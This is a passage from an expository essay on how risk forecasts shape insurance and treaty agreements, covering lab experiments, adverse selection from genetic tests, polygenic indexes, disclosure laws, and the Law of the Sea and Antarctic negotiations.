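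The players in both experiments started with equal resources, so they had little to argue about except how much to give. Hurlstone and colleagues describe a study by Tavoni and others in which three of the six players were richer than the rest. For the first three rounds, the experimenters made the poor players give the maximum and the rich players give nothing. When players could then choose, the rich still gave much less, and groups often failed. Groups succeeded much more often when players could announce pledges, because the rich could promise to make up the difference and the poor were willing to believe them. The rich players' offers partly served the same purpose as side payments in the treaty models.

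### Small stakes and short horizons

The Maastricht students earned about €18 each for an hour and a half, and the usual gamble put only €4.40 at risk. Suppose a student had savings of €10,000 and satisfaction that grew with the square root of total wealth. Insurance against that gamble would be worth about a hundredth of a cent to her. Tausch and colleagues predict much larger values because they treat the winnings as the student's entire wealth. People may think this way in a laboratory, but that gives little idea of what they would do to avoid losing a $300,000 house.

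These experiments also probably understate how many people would leave an agreement once a forecast showed they were likely to lose by staying, because the stakes were small and generosity cost participants little. If all three students had pooled everything, the one with an 80% chance of the larger sum would have given up €1.32 on average. Weidinger and colleagues offered a harvest bonus of at most £1.50 and eventually paid it to everyone. The second household in the earlier example would have to give up $150,000 to keep its word, and a country about to gain a decisive strategic advantage would have to give up far more.

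The threshold games are less sensitive to the size of the stakes. If every sum in Barrett and Dannenberg's game were a million times larger, the dividing line would still be a range of 15.8, provided that players cared only about their average result. The line depends on the ratio between the cost of acting and the loss from failing, which Hurlstone and colleagues admit is extremely difficult to match to the real climate. The players were also spending the experimenters' money, and Barrett and Dannenberg gave each of them €20 that they could not contribute, so that nobody would lose money of their own.

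The experiments were also short. The Maastricht students made three choices and learned the results only at the end, so they could not find out between choices what pooling with a bad risk would cost them. Weidinger's participants finished the basic game in about 11 minutes. None of them held a good field long enough to feel entitled to it, or had years to look for a way around the rule. But a short game also removes some of people's reasons for keeping an agreement. Players who will never knowingly meet again have no reputation to lose and, unlike the households in Denderski and Stoltenberg's model, will not need one another's help later. Even Hurlstone's ten-round game took place in one sitting under false names, so a player who broke a pledge in the last round had nothing more to fear from the others.

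## Genetic tests and insurance markets

Genetic testing shows how people respond to a forecast when more than a few euros are at stake. Buyers of life or long-term care insurance may pay premiums for decades, and some can learn from a test how likely they are to claim. The result can stay private, and lawmakers can decide whether insurers may use it.

### Two harms from one test

Insurers that see genetic test results will charge people according to their risk. People who have taken a test then can't insure against being born with a high risk, because the insurer already knows their risk. This is the Hirshleifer effect, and insurance economists call the danger of being charged more "premium risk". If only customers see the results, there is adverse selection, in which people with bad results drive up prices for everyone else. Banning insurers from using the results prevents the Hirshleifer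 effect but can cause adverse selection.

Suppose many people each have 100 and might lose 64, and satisfaction again grows with the square root of wealth. Most have a 10% chance of the loss, but carriers of a gene have a 50% chance. Everyone takes a test for the gene. Insurers sell only full cover and charge just enough to pay the claims. The table shows what insured people have left after buying cover and the certainty equivalent of uninsured people's prospects.

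| Who knows the results | Non-carriers, if 1 person in 20 is a carrier | Carriers, if 1 in 20 | Non-carriers, if 1 in 10 | Carriers, if 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 92.3 | 92.3 | 91.0 | 91.0 |
| Customers and insurers | 93.6 | 68.0 | 93.6 | 68.0 |
| Customers only | 92.3 | 92.3 | 92.2 (uninsured) | 68.0 |

A non-carrier will pay at most 7.84 for cover. If 5% of people are carriers, a single price for everyone is 7.68, so non-carriers stay and subsidise the carriers. If 10% are carriers, the single price is 8.96 and non-carriers leave. The remaining carriers then pay 32, the same as if insurers had seen their test results. A ban on insurers seeing the results therefore protects carriers completely from this higher price only if they make up less than about 5.6% of the population. Above that level, the ban doesn't help carriers and leaves everyone else uninsured.

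Real insurers can also sell partial cover. In a model by the economists Neil Doherty and Paul Thistle, people with good test results buy a cheap policy that covers only part of the loss, which people with bad results find unattractive. People with good results end up with less insurance than they want. Hoy and Polborn point out in *The Value of Genetic Information in the Life Insurance Market* (1998) that life insurers cannot sort their customers this way, because a customer can buy several small policies from different companies.

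Hoy and Polborn show that if results are private, anyone offered a free test will take it, because the result helps them decide how much insurance to buy and one person's test does not change the price. But if everyone takes the test, the price can rise so much that they would all have preferred, before knowing their results, that the test had never been invented. Bardey and De Donder (2024) report in *A Welfare Analysis of Genetic Testing in Health Insurance Markets* that Doherty and Thistle found people have no incentive to take a test if insurers can see who has taken one.

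Private results can also benefit everyone. Suppose only high-risk people buy life insurance, because the price is too high for people who believe their risk is average. A new test shows some of the uninsured that their risk is fairly high, so they buy. If their risk is still lower than that of the existing customers, the average claim falls and existing customers pay a lower price. The new customers get cover they now know they want, and those with good results remain uninsured.

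### What people do with a bad result

Huntington's disease provides the clearest evidence of adverse selection. This inherited brain disease affects roughly one person in 10,000, usually starts between 30 and 50, and causes death about 20 years later. A child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation, and since 1993 a test has been able to show whether the child has it. Carriers will typically need care for at least ten years, so long-term care insurance is very valuable to them.

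*Genetic adverse selection* (Oster, Shoulson and colleagues, 2010) found that carriers of the Huntington disease mutation were up to five times as likely as the general population to own long-term care insurance. The 2009 working version reported ownership rates of about 10% in the general population, 25% among people with an affected parent, and close to 50% among those who had tested positive. The rate for people who had tested positive was 30 percentage points higher than for those who had tested negative. Children of an affected parent inherit the mutation by chance, so differences in caution or income are unlikely to explain this gap. Most of the increase in ownership also came after testing.

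The study followed about 1,000 people at risk, but only about 10% took the test, so the comparison between carriers and non-carriers is based on roughly 100 people. Oster and colleagues also had to infer the test results from later symptoms and from what participants said about their own status. But the gap in insurance ownership is large, and people with one affected parent, whose risk is between that of carriers and non-carriers, also had an ownership rate between the two.

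Test results for a gene that only raises the odds of a disease also affect what insurance people buy. People who inherit the APOE4 variant are more likely to develop Alzheimer's disease. In the REVEAL trials, researchers gave APOE results to relatives of Alzheimer's patients. According to *Psychological, behavioral and social effects of disclosing Alzheimer's disease biomarkers*, a systematic review, 16.7% of carriers in the first trial changed their long-term care insurance within a year, compared with 1.9% of non-carriers. The researchers found no difference in changes to life, health or disability insurance.

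*Genetic Testing For Alzheimer's And Long-Term Care Insurance* (Taylor, Cook-Deegan and colleagues, 2010) reports on the second trial. Among carriers, 23.7% increased their long-term care cover or planned to, compared with 8.7% of people with the most common genotype. In a separate survey of elderly people in North Carolina, Taylor and colleagues estimated the probability of entering a nursing home at 12.7% for carriers and 10.1% for people with the common genotype. The trial participants therefore responded strongly to a gene that made only a modest difference to that probability.

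Everyone in these trials had a parent or sibling with Alzheimer's, and many had volunteered because they wanted to know their risk, so they were not typical insurance customers. In a further analysis of the second trial, cited in the systematic review, only carriers who had approached the researchers themselves were more likely to plan a change in cover. In another study, 76% of people said they would get long-term care insurance if they learned that they carried APOE4, several times the share who did anything about it in the trials. Rodriguez-Rincon, Parkinson and colleagues (2022) reviewed the research for British insurers in *Assessing the Impact of Developments in Genetic Testing on Insurers' Risk Exposure* and concluded that adverse selection was possible but its extent unclear.

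Even a strong response to bad results does little harm to a market if few people get them. Oster and colleagues modelled a single insurer selling long-term care cover to ordinary customers and to a minority who know they will need it. The insurer does best by selling to both groups until the minority reaches about 3% of the population, at which point it abruptly switches to selling only to the minority, at a much higher price. In 2009 they estimated that if everyone eligible took every relevant test, this minority would be about 0.1% of the population. They concluded that keeping results private would benefit customers for the immediate future, but that letting insurers see them would be better if the minority grew past the 3% threshold.

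### Predicting common diseases

Oster and colleagues' calculation assumes that a few people get terrible news and everyone else learns nothing. A polygenic index, by contrast, gives everyone some information about their risk of a common disease. It estimates that risk by adding up the small effects of a million or more genetic variants. Companies already sell risk assessments based on these indexes, often for less than $150.

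*Genetic prediction and adverse selection* (Azevedo, Beauchamp and Karlsson Linnér, 2024, revised May 2026) estimates how much adverse selection polygenic indexes could cause in critical illness insurance. This insurance pays a lump sum when a doctor diagnoses the policyholder with a listed disease, most often a cancer or heart disease. Because it covers specific diseases that geneticists have studied closely, its costs are easier to predict from genetic data than those of life or health insurance.

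Azevedo and colleagues used the UK Biobank, a research database that links the genetic data of about 500,000 people to their medical records. They analysed only the 446,570 participants of European ancestry, because good polygenic indexes are not yet readily available for other groups. They modelled a contract that a person buys at 35 and that pays out if the buyer develops the disease by 65. In the model, insurers know about family history, weight, smoking and other ordinary risk factors, and charge one price to everyone whose risk based on these factors is within 25% of the average. Customers know these factors and their own polygenic index.

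For example, men in this group have an average 5.2% risk of prostate cancer by age 65. The current index explains 9.9% of the variation in men's underlying susceptibility, and Azevedo and colleagues expect future indexes to explain between 18% and 57%. Geneticists can already attribute 18% to a set of measured variants, and the 57% estimate comes from comparing identical with fraternal twins. If an index explained 18%, a man at the 5th percentile of risk in the group would have a 0.4% risk and a man at the 95th percentile a 16.5% risk. An insurer without the index would charge both men the same.

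### The implicit tax

To measure how badly this would disrupt the market, Azevedo and colleagues use the implicit tax, devised by the economist Nathaniel Hendren. Take a customer whose risk is *r*, and suppose that everyone in the group with a risk at least as high also buys. Their average risk is *R*, and the price has to cover it. Then:

implicit tax = [*R* / (1 − *R*)] ÷ [*r* / (1 − *r*)] − 1

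If the customer's risk is 5% and the average among the buyers is 8%, the fair premium for her alone is 5.3 cents per dollar of cover. The premium that covers everyone is 8.7 cents, about 65% more. She will pay it only if she is risk-averse enough to value the insurance that highly. If she drops out, the average risk of the remaining buyers rises, and the next customer faces the same choice.

The tax varies by customer, and Azevedo and colleagues report its lowest value among the 80% of customers with the lowest risks. A market can serve more than the riskiest fifth of the group only if someone is willing to pay at least this much extra. Hendren found values of 7% to 35% in markets that worked, and 43% to 83% in markets that had unravelled, where insurers refused to sell.

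| Disease covered | No genetic data | Current index | Future index, low estimate | Future index, high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer | 6.3% | 59.8% | 86.8% | 426.9% |
| Breast cancer | 7.2% | 36.9% | 57.5% | 109.8% |
| Colorectal cancer | 6.3% | 26.5% | 61.5% | 410.1% |
| Coronary artery disease | 6.3% | 17.9% | 64.9% | 134.2% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 5.8% | 37.0% | 71.4% | over 1,000% |
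| Schizophrenia | 5.8% | 42.1% | 178.3% | over 1,000% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 7.0% | 117.9% | over 1,000% | over 1,000% |
| All of these that affect men | 8.9% | 30.8% | 54.4% | 243.9% |
| All of these that affect women | 9.0% | 26.7% | 45.6% | 145.6% |

If every customer knew their current index, insurance against prostate cancer or Alzheimer's alone would be in or above the range where markets failed. Real policies usually cover 20 to 50 conditions, so the last two rows are closer to what insurers sell. Both are in the range of working markets with current indexes, but in or above the range of failed markets with future ones.

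The largest percentages are easy to misread because Alzheimer's and schizophrenia are rare in the years this contract covers, with average risks of 0.1% and 0.2%. A small absolute difference in risk can therefore be a very large percentage difference, even though the premium would still be low.

Covering several diseases helps because a person with a high risk of one may have a low risk of another. *Future implications of polygenic risk scores for life insurance underwriting* argues from this that polygenic scores are unlikely to affect the market much. Azevedo and colleagues' results only partly support this argument. Under the low estimate, bundling the diseases reduces the tax on men from 86.8% for prostate cancer alone to 54.4%. But the risk of a covered disease among men in the same price group would still range from 7.8% at the 5th percentile to 50.4% at the 95th. Under the high estimate,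 it would range from 0.7% to 91.3%.

The implicit tax leaves out how much customers want insurance, so Azevedo and colleagues built a second model from an American survey of people's attitudes to risk. The model covers only heart conditions, and they set it up so that 30% of people buy insurance when nobody has genetic data. That share falls to 21.4% if everyone knows their current index, and to zero with either estimate of future indexes. They also assumed that insurers pay out only half of what they collect, so the insurance is already poor value for many buyers before anyone is tested.

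### Why the market has not collapsed

These are projections. The actual market for critical illness insurance is growing and covers as many as 100 million people worldwide. In a recent survey of American insurers, every company reported claims at or below what it had expected. Azevedo and colleagues attribute this to the small number of people who take genetic tests. They find that if only 10% of customers knew their index, there would be little adverse selection, however accurate the index was. If half knew it, then under the low estimate the contracts covering several diseases would be just below the range where markets fail, and under the high estimate they would be inside it.

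Both accuracy and take-up are hard to forecast. Azevedo and colleagues do not predict when indexes will reach either estimate. Among people of European ancestry, an index from a study of 5.4 million people already explains 45% of the variation in height, the trait that geneticists have studied most. The disease indexes explain only 2% to 10%. Insurers may get better at predicting disease without genetic data, although progress has been slow. The projections also assume that customers correctly combine their index with everything else they know about their health. A customer who misunderstood or ignored the index would be less likely to drop out.

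In Britain, many more people may soon learn their scores. The UK government's *Code on Genetic Testing and Insurance* (2026) describes plans for the National Health Service to try out scores that combine genetic and other risk factors, working with Our Future Health, a research programme that aims to recruit up to five million people. The same review found that insurers were largely content and felt sufficiently protected against customers who know more than insurers do.

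### Disclosure and bans

If customers have to disclose their results, adverse selection disappears and low-risk people can buy full cover at a low price, but high-risk people have to pay more. Under the low estimate of future indexes, and ignoring interest and overheads, a fair price for $100,000 of prostate cancer cover would be $400 for the man at the 5th percentile and $16,500 for the man at the 95th. Without the index, each would pay about $5,200.

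A duty to disclose may also discourage people from taking tests that could help them, as it did in Bardey, De Donder and Mantilla's laboratory experiment. The UK government has anecdotal evidence that some people delay testing because of insurance, and is looking for systematic evidence. People also avoid tests for other reasons. *Impact of Genetic Testing on Surveillance and Prevention* (Filipova and Hoy, 2009) cites a review in which only 9% to 20% of people at risk of Huntington's asked for a free test, even when the result would stay out of their health records. A duty to disclose is also hard to enforce, because a customer can post a saliva sample abroad and not tell the insurer the result.

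According to the Florida Senate, the federal Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 stops health insurers from using genetic information to decide whom to cover and at what price, but it does not apply to life, disability or long-term care insurance. Some states go further. The Florida Senate's *HB 1189 — Genetic Information for Insurance Purposes* (2020) describes a law that stops life and long-term care insurers from asking for genetic information or using it to set prices. Gault's *State lawmakers push bill to stop insurance termination based on genetic tests* (2026) reports that New York legislators were still calling for a similar law in May 2026. Life insurers oppose such bans. One industry representative, quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *State genetic information bans not necessary, life insurance lobbyists say*, argued that individually priced policies depend on the insurer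 knowing what the applicant knows.

The Parliament of Canada's *Genetic Non-Discrimination Act* (2017) makes it a crime to require a person to take a genetic test or reveal a result as a condition of a contract. The penalty is a fine of up to $1 million, up to five years in prison, or both. The Supreme Court upheld these provisions in 2020 by five votes to four, according to Torys' *Genetic discrimination* (2020). The prohibitions cover tests of DNA, RNA and chromosomes, so an insurer can still ask about family history. *Canada's Genetic Non-Discrimination Act has only had a limited impact*, written by McGill University researchers for The Conversation, found that the law had a modest effect on life insurance. Before the law passed, two experts working for the Canadian Privacy Commissioner had predicted that it would have a negligible effect on the insurance market in the medium term, though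 neither modelled polygenic scores.

Britain relies on a voluntary agreement between the government and the Association of British Insurers. Insurers may ask for the result of only one predictive test, for Huntington's disease, and only when a customer applies for more than £500,000 of life insurance. In 2024, 93% of new life policies were below that limit. Insurers can apply to add other tests to the list, but none has done so in more than 20 years. The limit reduces the damage from adverse selection, because somebody who knows from a Huntington's test that she will die young can hide the result only when buying £500,000 of cover or less.

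Australia used to have a similar arrangement, under which life insurers could ask for genetic test results if the cover exceeded certain limits, such as $500,000 for death cover. In April 2026 its parliament replaced this with a ban that applies to any amount of cover, for decisions from 8 October 2026. Regulation Tomorrow's *Protecting genetic information is no joke* (2026) explains that life insurers may not ask for genetic results, encourage customers to provide them or recommend a test. They may still use a diagnosis of an existing disease, even if a doctor relied on a genetic test to make it. The government will review the ban after five years.

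### When customers may reveal good news

The Australian law still lets an insurer use a result that a customer volunteers, if she consents in writing and the result does not count against her. British insurers may also consider a volunteered result that offsets a worrying family history. In Florida, insurers may not set different prices even when a customer volunteers the information.

Whether a ban protects carriers can depend on this difference. Suppose that one person in 20 is a carrier, as in the first version of the earlier example, and that everyone has taken the test. Under a complete ban, everyone pays 7.68. If non-carriers can use their results to get cover for 6.4, they will do so, and the standard price will rise to 32 because only carriers will be left paying it. This happens even though no insurer has seen a bad result.

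If one person in ten is a carrier, non-carriers leave the market even under a complete ban. Letting them reveal their results gives them cheap insurance without making carriers any worse off. A complete ban therefore protects more people while bad results are rare, but a rule that lets people reveal good results may be better once bad ones are common.

When few people have taken a test, someone who shows no result has probably not been tested. Bardey and De Donder study how this changes as testing spreads, under consent laws like those of the Netherlands and Switzerland. People with good results reveal them, and people with bad results pretend to be untested. As more people take the test, more of those who show no result are hiding a bad one, which raises the price for the whole group. Eventually the untested prefer a separate contract with less than full cover, and people with bad results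 suddenly have to pay the full cost of their risk. In the example with one carrier in ten, this would happen once about 48% of people had taken the test.

More testing can still be worthwhile if people can act on the results. In Bardey and De Donder's model, a high-risk person can take a burdensome precaution, such as surgery to prevent breast cancer. If the burden becomes small enough, insurers again offer high-risk and untested people a shared contract, which requires them to take the precaution. Bardey and De Donder warn that encouraging testing before then may reduce overall welfare.

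### Compulsory cover

Governments can prevent both harms by making everyone buy the same insurance at the same price. In the example with one carrier in ten, everyone is left with 91.0, whatever the test results are and whoever sees them. Non-carriers stay in the pool because they can't opt out.

Compulsory insurance also has drawbacks. Taylor and colleagues point out that people at low risk would have to subsidise everyone else, and that a mandate for long-term care insurance would apply to many Americans who have too little wealth to protect or cannot afford the premiums. Filipova and Hoy add that a person with compulsory cover does not pay for the extra scans and treatment that follow from her genetic test, so she has no reason to consider whether the test is worth what it costs the pool. They show that people with public insurance may therefore demand a test that leaves everyone worse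 off, although they would refuse the same test if private insurers set premiums according to the result. But the risk of a higher premium can also lead people to refuse tests that would have improved their health.

### Buying insurance before the test

Someone who buys a long-term policy at the pooled price before taking a genetic test can keep that price if the result is bad. According to the UK government, most British life and critical illness insurers cannot change the terms once a customer has accepted them, even if she does not claim for 50 years. Buying early does little for people who have already had a bad result, and insurers in other markets may be freer to change their terms. Taylor and colleagues note that American insurers in danger of insolvency sometimes raise long-term care premiums for all their customers.

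These policies bind the insurer more tightly than the customer, who can usually stop paying. Suppose that, in the example where one person in ten is a carrier, everyone signs up before the test at a price of 8.96, payable later. Non-carriers will cancel when they get their results, because they would rather go without cover than pay more than 7.84. The insurer will then collect 8.96 from each remaining customer and pay an average of 32 in claims. If everyone pays the whole 8.96 before the test, non-carriers gain nothing by cancelling, so they stay in the pool. But not everyone can afford to pay for decades of insurance at once.

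The economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a different solution in 1994. People would buy separate insurance against a bad test result, which Filipova and Hoy call genetic risk insurance. In the example, if insurers can see the results, someone with a bad result pays 32 for ordinary cover instead of 6.4. A policy that pays out the difference of 25.6 would cost 2.56, since one person in ten will need it. Everyone would then pay 2.56 before the test and a net 6.4 afterwards, for a total of 8.96, the same as if the test did not exist. Ordinary insurers could charge each customer a fair price without causing adverse selection, and nobody would have to avoid a useful test for fear of higher premiums.

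This works only if people buy the policy before they learn about their risk, and many people already know something about it. Someone whose father has Huntington's knows that her chance of carrying the mutation is 50%. If she had the same chance of carrying the gene in the example, the policy would cost her 12.8 instead of 2.56. People could also secretly take a test by post and buy the policy only if the result was bad, which would bring adverse selection into the new market.

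People do not always buy insurance while they are ignorant of their risk. When Taylor and colleagues wrote, fewer than 10% of Americans over 50 had long-term care insurance, even though seven in ten people who reach 65 will need some long-term care. One reason, according to Taylor and colleagues, is that people have no clear sign of their future needs while they are young and premiums are low. The researchers think coverage might increase if both customers and insurers knew the customer's APOE genotype, because each could then see what the insurance was worth.

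## Forecasts in real negotiations

Much of the evidence about forecasts and treaties comes from histories of particular negotiations. Researchers can count how many people buy insurance after a genetic test, but there are far fewer treaties, and they differ from one another in many ways.

### Young's argument from international regimes

Oran Young's claim about uncertainty inspired some of the treaty models. He studied international regimes, the rules and institutions through which states manage shared problems. In *The politics of international regime formation*, Young (1989) asks why states create regimes for some problems but fail to do so for others that look similar. He draws on agreements about fur seals, Antarctica, the ozone layer and pollution in the Mediterranean.

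States usually need everyone's consent to create a regime, so any government that expects to lose can hold out for better terms. Young's answer is Brennan and Buchanan's veil of uncertainty. A government that doesn't know what position it will end up in has a selfish reason to look for terms it could accept in any position. Negotiators who don't know who will gain may also spend more time looking for ways to increase the total benefit and less arguing over shares.

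Young thinks other conditions matter too, including leadership and sudden crises. Governments adopted two conventions on nuclear accidents in 1986, a few months after the Chernobyl disaster. Governments learned much from the disaster about the danger but little about which country would suffer next, so the uncertainty it removed was a kind that does little to help agreement. With acid rain, countries' positions are mixed rather than unknown. Young considers the problem easier to solve in Europe than in North America because some European countries, such as West Germany, both cause a lot of the pollution and suffer from it.

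Young's claim is hard to test because nobody measured how uncertain the negotiators were. After a negotiation succeeds, analysts can easily conclude that the negotiators must have been uncertain enough.

### Treaties that expire

Uncertainty can also prevent agreements. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos argues that states may refuse to sign if they expect later events to change what they will get from an agreement. An expiry date gives them some insurance, because a country that turns out to be losing is bound by the terms for only a limited time. Her formal model predicts that states will choose a limited term more often when they are more uncertain or more risk-averse, and less often when a limited term has serious drawbacks. She tests these predictions on a random sample of agreements from several fields, and the data strongly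 support them.

In a later book, *The Continent of International Law* (2016), Koremenos reports that the typical agreement in her random sample has a limited term. Over 80% of the economic agreements do, and just over half of the environmental ones. This is surprising if, as many scholars of international relations believe, states make their promises credible by restricting their own future choices.

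The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 shows how an expiry date can help countries agree. The agreement set export quotas, and countries that expected to grow and sell more coffee did not want permanent ones. A limited term let them accept the first quotas and bargain for larger ones later. Members changed the distribution of quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983.

A short treaty provides less insurance than a long one that holds. Suppose two households have 100 each, one of them will lose 64 this year, and one will lose 64 next year. Between the two years, a forecast will predict who bears the second loss, and it will be right 90% of the time. Under a two-year contract that neither can leave, each household has 68 in both years. Under a one-year contract, each has 68 in the first year, but they must bargain again after seeing the forecast, so the second year is worth only 65.5 to each. Without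 any contract it would be worth 64, so a short agreement is still worthwhile if a long one would not hold.

Koremenos's sample contains only agreements that states concluded, so it can show how states dealt with uncertainty in their treaties but not how often uncertainty, or a forecast that removed it, prevented a treaty. Her results also concern uncertainty about what will happen after signing, whereas Young was mainly concerned with what governments know while they negotiate. Both could be right if governments agree more easily when they do not know who will gain but can reopen the terms once they find out.

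### Putting a price on seabed mining

The best-documented use of a forecast during treaty talks was at the Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea, which ran from 1973 to 1982. Companies hoped to collect metal-rich lumps called nodules from the deep ocean floor, and the conference had to decide who could mine them and on what terms. Most governments accepted that the seabed beyond national waters was the "common heritage of mankind", but disagreed about what that meant. GAO's *The Law Of The Sea Conference* (1979), a report by the US Congress's audit office, explains that industrialised countries thought it allowed anyone to mine without claiming territory. Developing countries, which made up 119 of the 156 delegations, leaned towards a stricter reading that barred individual states from exploiting what belonged to everyone.

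By 1978 the delegates were working on a compromise. Private and state-owned companies would mine under contract and pay a new International Seabed Authority, which would also run its own mining company, the Enterprise. Tommy Koh of Singapore chaired the group that negotiated the payments.

Koh's explanatory memorandum of May 1978 describes an early dispute over whether the group should discuss figures. Some delegates thought it pointless to fix rates for an industry that did not exist. They recalled the enormous cost overruns on the Alaska pipeline and in the North Sea oilfields, and wanted to settle only general principles. The group decided to try anyway and asked financial experts from the delegations to help. The experts found that they needed a common set of assumptions to hold a discussion, and agreed that the best available study was a cost model from the Massachusetts Institute of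 Technology (MIT).

According to the model, a mine would cost about $560 million to develop and $100 million a year to run, and it would sell about $260 million worth of metal a year. Koh proposed that a company recover its development costs over ten years, at $56 million a year, which would leave net proceeds of $104 million a year during that time. Delegations had proposed different combinations of a charge on sales and a share of net proceeds, and Koh could compare them using the model's figures.

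| Proposal | Payments from one mine over 20 years |
|---|---|
| India | $1,600 million |
| Norway (charge on sales and share of proceeds) | $1,050 million |
| Norway (charge on sales only) | $728 million |
| Soviet Union (charge on sales only) | $390 million |
| United States | $355 million |
| Japan | $240 million |
| European Economic Community | $151 million |

The proposals had been hard to compare because they applied different percentages to different things. The United States, for example, wanted the Authority to share in only a fifth of the net proceeds, arguing that the rest came from transporting, processing and selling the metal. India wanted it to share in all of the net proceeds. Koh's calculations showed how much each formula would produce, and by that measure India was asking for more than ten times what the European Economic Community was offering.

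The model also helped delegates improve their own proposals. In a later statement to Koh's group, the Norwegian delegation reported that India's proposal would leave a mining company with a return of about 6.7% a year after US taxes. Norway's first proposal would leave it with about 14.5%. The Norwegian delegate then visited MIT and tried several alternatives. One included a $5 million payment when the company signed its contract, which reduced the return to 13.75%. He dropped this option because the industrialised countries already objected to heavy upfront payments.

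His preferred version would give the Authority $981 million from each mine through a sales charge and a share of the proceeds, or $702 million through a sales charge alone. These totals use MIT's assumption of 25 years of production, so they are not directly comparable with those in the table. The company would earn about 15.3% either way. With the sales charge alone, it would pay $279 million less, but it would pay much of the money earlier and owe it even if the mine made no profit. The delegate argued that early, reliable payments made the two systems roughly equal in value to the Authority as well. Countries with different economic systems could therefore choose different ways to pay without one of them getting a much better deal.

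*The computer as mediator* (Sebenius 1982) examines this negotiation and three others in which delegates used models. Sebenius concludes that delegates can use a model to identify possible gains for both sides if they consider it independent and credible. A model can also help a delegate abandon an entrenched position without appearing to concede to an opponent, because he can say that the analysis convinced him.

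Accuracy seems to have mattered less to the delegates than having the same figures. Koh warned that reality might differ greatly from the group's assumptions. MIT assumed that the nodules were 2.8% metal, but several delegations cited newer studies that put the figure at 2.4%. If costs stayed the same, this difference alone would cut annual sales from $260 million to about $223 million and net proceeds from $104 million to $67 million. Higher metal prices could raise both. The delegates kept using the model even though they knew its most important result could be wrong by a third.

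This forecast was mostly about how much money there would be. Delegates already knew whether their countries were likely to mine the seabed or to receive other countries' payments, so the model could remove little uncertainty about who would gain. The case is good evidence that a shared forecast can help people bargain over a known conflict of interest, but poor evidence about what happens when a forecast first reveals that conflict.

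### How much the seabed model achieved

According to Koh's figures from 1978, the United States was already offering to pay for mining rights, and its offer was still more than $1.2 billion below India's demand after the experts had adopted the MIT model. In a popular version of the story, by contrast, the model was decisive. LitCharts' *Law of the Sea Conference*, a study guide, summarises the account in the negotiation handbook *Getting to Yes*. In that account, India demanded that companies pay for mining rights, the United States refused, and the two compromised after reviewing the model.

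GAO reported that delegates still had not agreed on the payments at the end of that year's session. One delegate later called the group's revised proposals "tremendous progress", except for two paragraphs on financial terms, according to a United Nations record of the conference. Another welcomed Koh's scheme but considered some of the figures unrealistic, according to a United Nations record of a committee meeting. The conference eventually settled the financial terms, as Sebenius (1984) describes in *Negotiating the Law of the Sea*.

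J. D. Nyhart, the MIT professor who led the work on the model, wrote with Samarasan in *The Elements of Negotiation Management* (1987) that it "helped to bring consensus". However, they present the paper as a reasoned argument and say that it does not rest on research findings. People who build a model also have a reason to credit it for an agreement that follows. Koh's skill as chairman and years of bargaining over the rest of the treaty could also explain why the delegates agreed.

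The agreement on payments did not save the wider deal. In 1981 a new US administration said it had to review the whole text before accepting a treaty. *The Development of the Regime for Deep Seabed Mining* (Nandan, Lodge and Rosenne, 2002) reports that the United States, West Germany and Britain rejected the 1982 convention, mainly because of its rules on seabed mining. The most troublesome rules included requirements that companies transfer their technology and that members subsidise the Enterprise. A second agreement removed these requirements in 1994, after what Nandan and colleagues describe as major ideological, political and economic changes around the world.

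The rejection followed a change of government in Washington, and the later settlement followed the end of the Cold War. A better forecast did not cause either one. Sebenius had warned in 1982 that models might be irrelevant when negotiators' basic values clash, and the dispute over technology and subsidies was largely about how far an international body should control an industry.

The Seabed Authority has since commissioned new work, described in MIT Materials Systems Laboratory's *Development of an Economic Model* (2022), on how different payment systems would affect its own income and the mining companies. This time there are competing models, and a comparison published by the International Seabed Authority (2022) includes Chinese and German ones. Greenpeace (2026) also made a forecast, telling delegates that mining would produce too little shareable revenue to justify it. In March 2026,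 Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary of the Thirty-first Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority* reported that some countries and companies were ready to begin mining. Nearly fifty years after Koh's memorandum, nobody had yet been able to compare the first model's forecast with results from a commercial mine.

### Antarctica before anyone knew what was there

The Antarctic Treaty is closer to an agreement behind a veil. When twelve countries signed it in 1959, seven of them claimed parts of the continent, and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped. The treaty set these claims aside without settling them, banned military activity and protected scientific research. It contained no rules on mining. Nobody knew whether Antarctica had minerals worth extracting, or whose claim they would lie in. Under Article XII, any country with a vote could call a conference to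 review the treaty from 1991, 30 years after it came into force.

Information about minerals improved a little in the 1970s. A scientific drilling ship found traces of natural gas under the Ross Sea, and soon after, the price of oil roughly quadrupled. The gas was weak evidence of a valuable deposit, and the higher price was a real change in circumstances. Both made mining seem more likely without indicating which country would benefit.

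The treaty countries agreed in 1977 to hold off mining while they worked on rules for it. They began formal negotiations in 1982, when many of them thought a major discovery would make agreement much harder. In 1988 they adopted a convention that would have allowed mining under strict conditions. Opening any area to development would have required consensus in a commission.

This convention never took effect because Australia and France announced in 1989 that they would not join. Both claimed territory, so it could not enter into force without them. In 1991 the treaty countries signed a protocol that banned mining instead. From 2048, 50 years after the protocol took effect, any country with a vote can call a conference to review it. The original treaty also let countries call a review in 1991, but none did.

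This history fits Young's claim in some respects. Governments agreed in 1959 without knowing what they might be giving up, and they negotiated both the 1988 convention and the 1991 ban before anyone had found a deposit worth mining. But in 1959 the United States and the Soviet Union also wanted to keep each other's forces out of Antarctica, and scientists from both countries had just worked there during the International Geophysical Year. These reasons might have been enough to produce an agreement even if geologists had already mapped the minerals.

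Governments moved from regulating mining to banning it more because attitudes changed than because they had new estimates of mineral wealth. An Argentine supply ship spilled fuel off the Antarctic Peninsula in January 1989, and the *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska two months later. Young notes that the Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition, an alliance of environmental groups, considerably influenced negotiations about the continent. Oil had also become much cheaper since the early 1980s, so governments gave up less by banning mining. The treaty lasted through these changes, but no one had a reliable forecast that one country's sector held great mineral wealth, so the treaty's ability to survive such a forecast was never tested.

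### When the salmon moved

The United States and Canada faced a conflict of this kind over salmon, which hatch in rivers, grow in the ocean and return to their home rivers to breed. On the way, many swim past the other country's fishing boats. Under the Pacific Salmon Treaty of 1985, the two countries agreed to prevent overfishing and to share the benefits so that each received the equivalent of what its own rivers produced. They set detailed catch limits for a few years at a time.

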